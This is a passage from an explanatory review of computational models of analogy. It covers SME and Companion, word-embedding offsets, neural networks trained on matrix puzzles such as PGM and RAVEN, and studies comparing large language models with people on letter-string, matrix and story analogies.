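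*A Computational Model for Solving Problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* describes a model that works without predicates. It applies transformations such as rotation to image-like representations, and its versions solved between 33 and 38 of the same 60 problems. The difference between the two models' scores suggests that relations between objects are useful for these puzzles, though the models also received different kinds of input. Neural networks trained on matrix puzzles, by contrast, usually start from pixels and learn from large numbers of solved examples.

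### Physics problems and moral dilemmas

Textbook problems test whether the inferences from an analogy are good enough to calculate with. The program MARS borrowed equations from worked examples in thermodynamics without any knowledge of the subject itself, but its user chose the example. A later program found its own examples in memory and checked its inferences. When the researchers removed these abilities, the program behaved more like a novice.

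The Educational Testing Service, which runs the Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students, carried out a more independent test of Companion, a larger system built around SME, using problems about moving objects. Companion could solve equations and had general problem-solving strategies, but it had no equations of physics and had to take them from solved problems.

In one problem, the solver must work out how far a ball falls in four seconds when someone drops it from a 100-metre building. The answer is about 80 metres. The same method works for an 81-metre building. If the building is only 10 metres tall, the ball hits the ground long before four seconds have passed, so copying the earlier solution gives a wrong answer. The examiners varied the problems in these two ways and four others: they asked for a different quantity, added irrelevant events, changed the everyday objects,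 or combined two problems into one.

For each kind of variation, Companion took nine quizzes of four problems and received the worked solutions after every quiz. The examiners then erased what it had learned and gave it the last four quizzes again, to measure how much the earlier quizzes had helped. They did this five times, with new problems each time. Forbus and colleagues report that Companion quickly transferred what it had learned under all six kinds of variation.

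This test partly answers the objection about tailored descriptions, because the examiners wrote the problems and solutions in predicate notation without knowing how Companion worked. However, they used an existing hand-built vocabulary of concepts, and Companion didn't have to read the problems in English, as a student would. The variations were also fairly close to the original problems.

Klenk and Forbus (2007) tried a more distant transfer, from linear motion to rotation. Their system used a worked solution to map one subject onto the other, then compared the theories of the two subjects to guess at further equations. It solved more rotation problems than a version that received the correct theory bit by bit.

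MoralDM applies analogy to moral dilemmas. In one of its scenarios, a dam will make 20 species of fish extinct. Opening the dam would save them but make two other species extinct. Fewer species would be lost if the dam were opened, but many people treat causing an extinction as something they must not do, whatever the benefit. Psychologists call this a protected value.

If a dilemma involves no protected value, MoralDM chooses the option with the better outcome. If the better outcome requires an action that violates a protected value, it prefers to do nothing. It recognises such actions partly by rules and partly by using SME to compare the dilemma with earlier ones. In several experiments its choices agreed with those of most participants, though this doesn't show that the choices were morally right. It gave more of the expected answers as its library of cases grew. The researchers rewrote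 each story in simplified English before a language program turned it into predicates.

The table shows the scale of these projects and of the two visual ones for which Forbus and colleagues published the same data.

| Task | Source of the descriptions | Descriptions | SME comparisons | Average relations per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric analogies | CogSketch | 299 | 873 | 16 |
| Odd-one-out task | CogSketch | 446 | 3,409 | 20 |
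| Thermodynamics | CyclePad | 8 | 4 | 89 |
| Physics exam | Educational Testing Service | 253 | 1,137 | 87 |
| Moral dilemmas | Language program | 41 | 420 | 31 |

The last column raises a difficulty for SME as a model of the mind. People can hold only about four items in short-term memory, and LISA's designers built a similar limit into their program, but a physics problem here has 87 relations on average. Forbus and colleagues accept that their descriptions may be two or three times larger than necessary, but even then some tasks would involve 20 or 30 relations. They reply that people can keep track of far more in subjects they know well, and that a system of relations joined by a higher-order relation may take up only one place in memory. This is plausible for experts, but it's less clear how it would apply to a student new to the subject.

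### Companion and the systems in use

Companion is a cognitive architecture, a single system meant to cover many kinds of thinking. It uses SME for matching, MAC/FAC for retrieval and SAGE for generalising. Besides physics, researchers have applied Companion to learning games, learning from simple texts and sketches, and modelling how people's ideas about a subject change.

It also runs an information kiosk at Northwestern University that answers questions about the computer science department. Analogy helps it interpret these questions. This is a narrower job than explaining heat flow because the questions concern one department and the system can compare them with questions whose meanings it has stored.

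The most widely used application of SME is the sketch worksheet, an exercise that students complete by drawing. An instructor draws the correct answer in CogSketch, which lists the spatial facts it finds. The instructor then attaches advice to the facts that matter. When a student draws an answer, SME aligns the two sketches and looks for alignable differences.

Suppose the instructor's diagram of the Earth has the core inside the mantle, and the student draws the mantle inside the core. SME aligns the two diagrams and detects the difference, and the worksheet shows the advice the instructor wrote for that difference. A pixel comparison would also flag harmless differences in size or position.

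Gentner and Forbus report that more than 30 worksheets for introductory geoscience are available online, and that classes at several age levels have used such worksheets. They take this as evidence that SME is robust. It shows that SME works on drawings by people who know nothing about the program, but it isn't a measure of how much the students learn. The task also suits SME unusually well, because both sketches show the same subject, CogSketch describes them in the same vocabulary, and the instructor has already decided which differences are worth mentioning.

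## Analogy from word statistics and trained networks

The systems built around SME all relied on a vocabulary of relations that people had written. Statistical programs instead represent each word or image by an embedding, or vector, which is a list of numbers learned from data. A relation is a direction or pattern in those numbers.

### The parallelogram rule

The idea is older than SME. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space where similar concepts lie close together. If A is to B as C is to D, then the step from C to D should have the same length and direction as the step from A to B. The four points form a parallelogram, so the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point

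I = C + B − A

Their space came from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were from one another. Three dimensions fit the ratings reasonably well. Rumelhart and Abrahamson picked animals at random for A, B and C, calculated the ideal point, and gave 35 students four possible answers at increasing distances from it. For "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", the options were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the solution was cow.

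The students' first choice was the option nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The chance of choosing an option was roughly proportional to exp(−2.9d), where d is its distance from the ideal point. By this formula, people should choose an option half a unit farther away about a quarter as often, since exp(−1.45) is 0.23. Half a unit is about the distance between a camel and an antelope.

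This very simple method fits well, but its space came from human judgements. Thirty animals make 435 pairs to rate, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary.

### King minus man plus woman

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) obtained the space from text instead. Their Skip-gram network receives one word and learns to predict the words around it. Training adjusts each word's vector, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The network is not trained to solve analogies. The method became known as word2vec, after the software the researchers released.

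The best-known example of the parallelogram rule with such vectors is "man is to woman as king is to what?" Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. In the invented vectors below, the first number represents royalty and the second represents femaleness. The rule gives

king − man + woman = (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 2)

No word lies exactly at (5, 2), so the program looks for the closest one. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

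| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (5, 2) | Cosine with king |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| castle | (4, 0) | 0.928 | 0.981 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.919 | 0.832 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.747 | 0.614 |

The closest word is king, which is already in the question. Mikolov and colleagues discard the three question words before they search, and the answer is then queen. If the program ignored man and woman and looked for the nearest neighbour of king, it would return castle, as the last column shows. In this example, the step from man to woman helps to find the answer, but only because the program has first ruled out king.

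Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. Their best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of news text, reached 65.6% accuracy. The best publicly available vectors they compared had reached 24.6%. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

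Some errors show how loosely an offset specifies a relation. Given "big is to bigger", one set of vectors completed "small" with "larger", and given "copper is to Cu", it completed "uranium" with "plutonium". Both answers are related to the correct ones, but neither has the required relation to the word it was paired with.

The overall percentage also depends on the mix of questions. Mikolov and colleagues combined short lists of word pairs, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Countries and capitals make up more than half of the questions about meaning, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics web page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*. Accuracy on individual relations ranges from 10.53% to 99.41%.

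### Why offsets appear at all

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace the effect to a ratio that such methods build on:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

M(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, P(i, j), divided by the probability expected by chance, P(i)P(j). It is above 1 when the words occur together more often than chance predicts. Word analogies are stronger in vectors based on the logarithm of M than in vectors based on M itself.

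A small example suggests why. Suppose the ratio with "she" is 0.5 for man and 2 for woman, and 0.4 for king and 1.6 for queen. Going from the male word to the female word multiplies the ratio by four in both pairs. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so on a log scale both changes add log 4.

Analogies also hold in word vectors when researchers remove from the text all the word pairs for a relation, such as man–woman and king–queen. The vectors must therefore get much of the relation from the other words. This is an advance on hand-written predicates because nobody had to decide that gender or royalty was worth encoding.

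### How much the offset contributes

According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), researchers often use word analogies to show that vectors contain more than word similarity. Linzen (2016) tested this in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* by letting the program answer with any word, including those in the question. In questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?", the nearest word was the third question word (here, king) in 93% of cases and the second (woman) in another 5%.

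*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains this by splitting the score into parts. Choosing queen over king raises the score because the step from king to queen resembles the one from man to woman, but this gain is usually smaller than the loss from queen being less similar to king than king is to itself.

A person solving the problem would also rule out the question words, as Linzen acknowledges. His objection is to treating success after this exclusion as evidence that the vectors encode each relation as a consistent offset. Once the question words are gone, the right answer may simply be the nearest word left. He therefore compared the standard method with simpler ones that use less of the question:

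| Method (question words excluded) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on plurals |
|---|---|---|
| Full offset rule | 0.60 | above 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbour of the third word only | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Third word minus the offset, so the wrong direction | not given | 0.45 |

For plurals, the test mostly measures whether "bananas" is close to "banana". Even moving in the wrong direction often gives the right answer. But across all 14 relations, the offset adds 0.36 to the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method, so the criticism explains only part of the original result.

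Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For cities and states it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, which is partly unavoidable because a state has many cities. The drop from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals is harder to explain, since each country in that list has one capital.

The parallelogram rule also has a mixed record as a model of people. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected people's completions of simple verbal analogies. The rule predicted the most common answer relatively well, but a rule that just picks a word similar to one of the question words generally accounted better for the full range of answers.

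Peterson and colleagues asked people how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and their judgements broke two rules of distance in a vector space. The distance from one relation to another is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third relation is never shorter than the direct route. More text or longer vectors would not remove the conflict, because it comes from using distance to represent similarity.

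### Turney's Latent Relation Mapping Engine

The offset rule completes one pair of words at a time, whereas SME was built to align two systems with several parts each. Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, attempted this larger task with word statistics five years before word2vec.

His program, LRME, receives two lists of terms. For the atom and the solar system, one list contains solar system, sun, planet, mass, attracts, revolves and gravity. The other contains atom, nucleus, electron, charge, attracts, revolves and electromagnetism, in a different order. LRME has to pair each term in one list with a term in the other. It works as follows:

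1. Form every pair of terms within each list, such as sun and solar system. Turney's 20 problems produced 1,694 pairs.
2. Search 50 billion words of web pages for short phrases that contain both terms, with at most three words between them. This found about two million phrases.
3. Turn the phrases into patterns by replacing the terms with X and Y, and some of the other words with a wild card. "A sun centered solar system illustrates" yields "X centered Y", among others.
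4. Count how often each pair occurs in each of the 33,240 most widely shared patterns, and give more weight to counts that exceed chance.
5. Compress each pair's counts into 300 numbers. The similarity of two relations is the cosine between their lists of numbers.
6. Try every possible mapping and keep the one with the highest total similarity.

The score for a mapping M adds up the similarity of every relation in the first list to its counterpart in the second:

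score(M) = Σ sim(aᵢ : aⱼ, M(aᵢ) : M(aⱼ)), for all i < j

Seven terms have 21 relations between them and can be mapped to seven others in 5,040 ways. Swapping the partners of two terms changes 11 of the 21 similarities between relations. In a program that only compared each term with its partner, the swap would change two of seven similarities.

Turney presents this as a statistical version of systematicity. To test it, he drew 200 three-term problems from the larger ones. LRME mapped 93.3% of the terms correctly using only the relations among those three terms, and 97.3% when it could also use their relations to the remaining terms. The extra terms made no significant difference to a program that compared terms by their attributes. This only partly agrees with Gentner's theory, because LRME has no higher-order relations. It can favour a mapping in which many relations agree, but it can't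 represent one relation as the cause of another.

### LRME against people and against SME

Ten of the 20 problems were scientific analogies and ten were common metaphors, such as "argument is war". Turney wrote the intended mappings, and 22 of his colleagues solved the same problems without seeing them. LRME's answers matched the intended mappings for 91.5% of the terms and the colleagues' answers for 87.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. LRME made no mistakes on 15 of the problems, including those comparing the solar system with the atom and water flow with heat. Its lowest score was 55.6%, on the comparison of a computer with a mind, where the colleagues scored 84.3%.

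The best program that compared attributes scored 55.9%. Adding each term's part of speech, which Turney had labelled by hand using his knowledge of the intended answers, raised the score to 76.8%. Even with these labels, comparing attributes did much worse than comparing relations, as Gentner's theory predicts.

Turney designed LRME to answer the complaint that SME relies too heavily on descriptions its users write by hand. SME's description of the solar system has 12 expressions, some nested inside others, while LRME's has seven terms and no structure. Gentner pointed out to him that newer programs could write SME's descriptions from sketches, physical models or text. Turney replied that these programs still contained a lot of hand-coded knowledge. CogSketch drew on more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts, and a program that read text used more than 28,000 phrase patterns.

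He also conceded that the objection applies to his own program. Someone still has to choose the terms, and that choice determines much of the analogy. The solar system list omits temperature, which SME had to exclude from its mapping. Every term has exactly one partner, so LRME never has to leave any out. The words "attracts" and "revolves" appear in both lists.

SME also adds candidate inferences to its mapping, whereas LRME pairs everything it receives but adds no inferences. LRME draws its relations from web pages in general, not from a particular event, a limitation that Turney compares to having memory for facts but not for episodes. It therefore could not compare the stories of Karla the hawk and Zerdia, because that analogy depends on who did what to whom in each story.

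### A million matrix puzzles

LRME still started from words, which are symbols that people have chosen, whereas deep neural networks can learn from the pixels of an image. Raven's matrices became a popular test of whether such networks could also learn abstract relations, but the standard test has only 60 problems, far too few to train a network.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program to generate matrix puzzles. The resulting dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), has 1.2 million training puzzles. The program starts each puzzle with one to four triples, each naming a relation, an object and an attribute. The triple [progression, shape, colour], for example, means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column. The program then picks specific values and draws the images. The network receives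 only the images, eight from the matrix and eight possible answers.

PGM is simpler in structure than its size suggests. A puzzle can have lines drawn behind its shapes, but *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) notes that reasoning about the lines is completely independent of reasoning about the shapes. Such a puzzle is a collection of separate rules and lacks the relations between relations that matter most in Gentner's theory.

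Standard image-recognition networks did poorly. The best of them, ResNet-50, chose the right answer 42.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers' own design, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), reached 62.6%. For each of the eight possible answers, WReN places the answer in the matrix, compares the nine images in pairs, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. The network learned from examples what to look for in each comparison, but its designers chose to have it compare images in pairs.

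Barrett and colleagues then changed the test puzzles in specific ways. In the table, "familiar puzzles" are new ones of the same kind as the training puzzles. The last column gives results for a network that also learned to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle.

| What was new in the test puzzles | Familiar puzzles | Test puzzles | Test puzzles, after training to name the rules |
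|---|---|---|---|
| Only the images | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Sizes or shades between those in training | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Two familiar triples together for the first time | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Two familiar attributes together for the first time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| A relation, object and attribute in a new triple | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
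| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Sizes or shades beyond those in training | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

The network did fairly well on values between those it had trained on, but little better than guessing on values outside that range. A network that had learned rules about the colour of lines could not apply them to the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues thought a person who had learned the rules for lines would almost certainly manage to apply them to shapes. SME would easily make this transfer if both descriptions used the same predicates.

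Learning to name the rules helped most when familiar rules appeared in new combinations. It barely helped with new triples or with values outside the training range, so having the right labels was not enough to make the network apply a relation to new material. The names are also a small vocabulary of symbols that people wrote, and the statistical approach was supposed to make such symbols unnecessary.

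### RAVEN and the answers that gave themselves away

A network can also do well on a multiple-choice test without solving the problems. Barrett and colleagues checked for this by training a network on only the eight possible answers to each problem. It scored 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, so the answers in PGM contained some clues, but not enough to explain WReN's result.

The next large collection, RAVEN, had a much worse leak. Mitchell recounts that Zhang and colleagues built it in 2019 because they considered PGM too uniform, and that its 70,000 puzzles were more varied. WReN scored 15% on RAVEN, the best network in their comparison scored 60%, and college students scored about 84%.

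Hu and colleagues then trained a standard network on RAVEN's answer choices without showing it the matrices. It scored about 90%, well above the students who saw the whole puzzle. It could do this because Zhang and colleagues had made each of the seven wrong answers by changing a single attribute of the right one.

Suppose the right answer is a large black pentagon. Three of the wrong answers change its shape, two change its colour and two change its size. Five of the eight choices are then pentagons, six are black and six are large. Only the right answer has the most common value of every attribute, so a network can find it by a majority vote.

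Because of this flaw, no one could tell from a high RAVEN score whether a network had reasoned about the matrix or used the shortcut. Hu and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with new ones designed to remove the clue, and called the result Impartial-RAVEN. Some networks that had done well on the original did much worse on the new version, while the group's own network outperformed the others.

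By 2021, several groups had beaten the scores of 62.6% and 60%, and researchers had begun competing for the highest accuracy on Impartial-RAVEN. They also kept using PGM's separate tests of generalisation. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) includes these tests alongside three other sets of problems. A PGM puzzle can contain up to 144 objects, while problems in the other sets have at most six. Researchers have since given matrix problems to large language models, which changes the question of how much special training a solver needs.

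### Pixels in, reasons out of sight

The networks' clearest advantage over SME was that their input needed less human preparation. The SME-based model of Raven's test needed people to prepare its images and choose its relations and strategies, whereas WReN learned from the pixels and the correct answers. Mitchell adds that such networks don't separate building a description from mapping it, a separation that was the main target of the 1992 criticism of SME.

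The networks needed an enormous amount of practice. People can take Raven's test without having seen a matrix before, and Mitchell points out that long preparation would spoil it as a measure of general ability. The SME-based model also needed no training puzzles, although its designers' knowledge of such tests partly took the place of training. After more than a million examples, the networks of this period could not transfer their skill to any other task. Mitchell thought it more promising to train a network on many different tasks, so that it learned to adapt to new ones, but researchers had hardly tried this on analogies.

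The reasons for an answer also became harder to inspect. SME lists the items it paired and the statements that support each pair, so a reader can find the step where a bad analogy went wrong. The offset from king to queen is a list of numbers with no label for the relation. With RAVEN, researchers had to remove the matrix and retrain the network to discover what it could be relying on.

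## Large language models on the same problems

The networks that learned matrix puzzles needed more than a million of them and could do little else. A large language model is a very large neural network trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, rather than to solve one kind of analogy. When a user types in a problem, the model continues the text with an answer. Researchers call such a test zero-shot if the model has had no training on the task itself.

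In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy and compared its answers with those of people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Melanie Mitchell, who had helped design Copycat, became a leading critic of the results. She and Keith Holyoak, who had helped design ACME and LISA, had been opponents in the 1990s.

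### GPT-3 against students

GPT-3 could read only text, so Webb and colleagues replaced the pictures in Raven's matrices with digits. One of their simpler matrices has the rows 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 ?. The answer is 5 because each row contains the same three digits. Harder matrices combine up to three rules or use logical operations.

GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students, though the best student made no mistakes. GPT-3's odds of producing the right answer were 1.88 times the students' odds, which is like the difference between 65% and 50% correct. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, though the correlation was modest (0.39).

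The digits gave GPT-3 some of the help that predicates give SME, because someone had already separated the objects and their properties. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that people taking Raven's test must do this themselves. They also found that people made about as many errors on the digit version as on the pictures, so both versions probably require similar reasoning once a person has identified the shapes.

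The letter-string problems used six kinds of change, such as advancing the last letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In the easiest problems, the target differed from the example only in its letters. Others required what Webb and colleagues called generalisations. If abcd changes to abce, the target might be iijjkkll, where groups replace single letters, or lkji, where the order is reversed. These generalisations resemble the slippages that Copycat makes.

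GPT-3 again did better than the average of 57 students, mostly because of its lead on the easiest problems. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse as the problems required more generalisations. But the researchers had decided which answer to each problem was correct, so the scores don't measure how good the other defensible answers were.

On four sets of verbal analogies, GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on three and scored slightly lower on the fourth. It had more trouble with stories from the collection that includes Karla the hawk, where Webb and colleagues asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. Both candidates contained events similar to the third story's, but only one had the same causes. GPT-3 usually chose correctly when all three stories had the same kinds of characters. When the characters differed, as they do between Karla's story and the one about the country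 Zerdia, its choices were not significantly better than guessing. The 54 students clearly outperformed it, and 15 of them chose correctly every time. In a first test, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays, which LISA's designers had used. Given only the puzzle, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading the story of the general who divides his army, it proposed several weak rays from different directions and could list the correspondences between the story and the puzzle. When two unrelated stories were added, it missed the analogy again until the researchers told it to consider the earlier stories. People respond in much the same way.

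GPT-3 failed on a task from research with children, who had to move gumballs into a bowl out of reach. It matched the parts of this problem to a story about a genie moving jewels, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense. It also had no memory for particular events, so it lost the general's story once the text left its input. It could therefore map an analogy it was given, but it couldn't search past experience for a base as MAC/FAC does.

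### Altered alphabets

GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, which contains many alphabets and some letter-string puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested it on a scrambled alphabet. Its accuracy fell on every kind of change, to 20% or less for sorting and for removing a repeated letter.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. Each problem included the new alphabet in full. They tested three OpenAI models and 263 people recruited online. The table gives average accuracy over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

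| Generalisations needed | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On problems that needed no generalisation, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models relied on similarity to their training text, because a solver that understood "the next one in the list" in general should do equally well with any list.

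The contrast between people and the models is much weaker on the harder problems, where people also did badly. On problems with one generalisation, people's accuracy fell sharply for symbols too. So the evidence that people are robust and the models are not comes mainly from the problems that need no slippage.

### What the failures show

One problem with Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet shows what the two sides disagree about. The alphabet is

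xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

and bfzt changes to bfzn. What does pdic change to? A solver can work it out in three steps:

1. The letters b, f, z and t are neighbours in this alphabet, and n comes directly after t.
2. The rule is therefore to replace the last letter by the next one in this alphabet.
3. The last letter of pdic is c, and s comes after c, so the answer is pdis.

A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would replace c with d and answer pdid, while one who copied the change literally would answer pdin.

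Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the failures to counting. In their view, the solver has to convert letters into positions, and language models were known to count badly. In this example, the letters of bfzt have positions 6 to 9, and the last position rises to 10. The letters of pdic have positions 21 to 24, so the last rises to 25, which is the position of s.

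They tested this explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up positions without being told to, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of about 200 people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. With code, 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had examined.

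Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that c is the 24th letter of an altered alphabet to see that s comes next. They had also tested whether the models could find neighbouring letters in these alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter almost every time, yet it failed many of the analogies. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic about letters out of their domain, so they thought that solving the problems by numbering the letters missed the point of the test.

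The check on neighbouring letters is good evidence against the simple counting explanation. But solving an analogy takes several such look-ups in a row, and a model that does each one reliably can still lose track when it has to answer immediately. The code experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. The improvement could have come from the extra reasoning as well as from the counting.

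Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, added children to the comparison. They gave five simple problems in each of three alphabets to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The average scores were:

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
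| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did at least as well as the children with Latin letters, but all four did worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models for the letters one and two places before or after a given letter. Llama had trouble doing this with symbols, which may partly explain its failures on the analogies. Claude did it well with all three alphabets, but its analogies still got worse, so the same explanation doesn't fit every model. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which again left the models no room to work through a problem in writing.

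### Moved blanks and reworded stories

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. In one version, the missing digit could be anywhere in the matrix, and in another, symbols replaced the digits.

| | Original matrices | Blank in a random position | Symbols in place of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models beat people on the original problems and did equally well with symbols, but their accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points when the blank moved. Counting is a less likely explanation here, since GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test matrix. The drop may occur because the answer in the original format is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. With the blank in the middle, the model has to use the digits on both sides.

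For the stories, the researchers looked at whether the order of the choices mattered. In one set, a mule called Julius thinks some pears look rotten and wants to check, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In the correct match, Cindy thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the incorrect match, she wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides they are probably boring.

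GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 sets when the right story came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. GPT-4's overall average of 86% was still higher than theirs, but that figure alone would not show that order affected its answers.

The correct stories also tended to follow the original sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded them to remove this clue, GPT-4's score fell to 72% and people's fell to 70%. GPT-4's score fell more, but 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

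### From words to symbols

In letter strings and digit matrices, the solver can see everything that matters. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wanted problems in which it also has to work out which facts about a familiar thing are relevant. One of them pairs words with symbols:

- horse, cat and dog each go with four asterisks
- ant and bee each go with six exclamation marks
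- chicken goes with two exclamation marks
- spider goes with eight exclamation marks

The answer for "human" is two asterisks, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and mammals get asterisks. Copycat has no concepts for animals. To give SME this problem, a modeller would have to choose legs and mammals from everything known about a horse, and that choice is most of the solution. The problem therefore tests the choice of relevant facts, which Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had accused SME of leaving to its users.

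Musker and colleagues gave four versions of this task to 62 students. Anthropic's Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students on any version. When the symbols depended on two categories, such as gender and generation in a family, GPT-4 scored about 70% and the students about 40%. GPT-4 scored only 20% to 30% when it had to match a number, such as the number of legs. The researchers attributed this to poor counting, which supports Webb and colleagues' general point that a model can fail an analogy for reasons other than an inability to reason by analogy.

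Another 132 students took a second test, in which the relations between the words mattered. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama did about as well as the students on the basic version. The researchers then changed it to find out how people and models reached their answers:

- When they shuffled the rows, the students did as well as before, but all three models did much worse.
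- When they removed the words and left only the symbols, the students and GPT-4 got about 90% and Claude 3 about 80%.
- When they put in unrelated words, such as "banana" and "fireplace", the students did only a little worse than on the basic version. Claude 3 and GPT-4 fell by 50 to 60 percentage points.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 could complete the symbols when they appeared alone, but did worse when unrelated words were added. Only eight students took the version with unrelated words, so the size of the drop in human performance is uncertain, but the models' drop is too large to be sampling error. Musker and colleagues concluded that language models show one way analogy could work, but probably not how it works in people.

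### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

All of these results come from older models, and most of the tests gave the models no space to reason before answering. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the scrambled-alphabet problems from the 2024 reply. In 600 problems the relevant letters were neighbours in the alphabet, and in another 600 they were two places apart. In a problem of the second kind, bfzt changes to bfzj, and pdic to pdie.

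| | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People (from the earlier study) | not given | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human average on the harder kind of problem, and GPT-5.4 answered almost every problem correctly. Long and colleagues do not report giving any model a tool for running code. They ran GPT-5.4 at three levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. At the lowest level, its accuracy on neighbouring letters was 89.3%.

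The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on this task were therefore not a permanent limit of language models. By Lewis and Mitchell's standard, a model that scores 97% on an unfamiliar alphabet has passed the part of their test that GPT-4 failed most clearly. This ability still varied widely among models in 2026. With letters two places apart, two weaker models, Qwen and GLM, repaired only 3% and 7% of the sequences with one wrong letter.

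The test also requires less analogy-making than it appears to. Every problem uses the same scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West made public in 2023, so it may have been in newer models' training data. The targets differ from the examples only in their letters, so no problem requires a slippage like the ones that lead to wyz or mrrjjjj. Accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-5.4 improved at finding analogies or at the look-ups that earlier models may have got wrong.

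### No shared test with SME or Copycat

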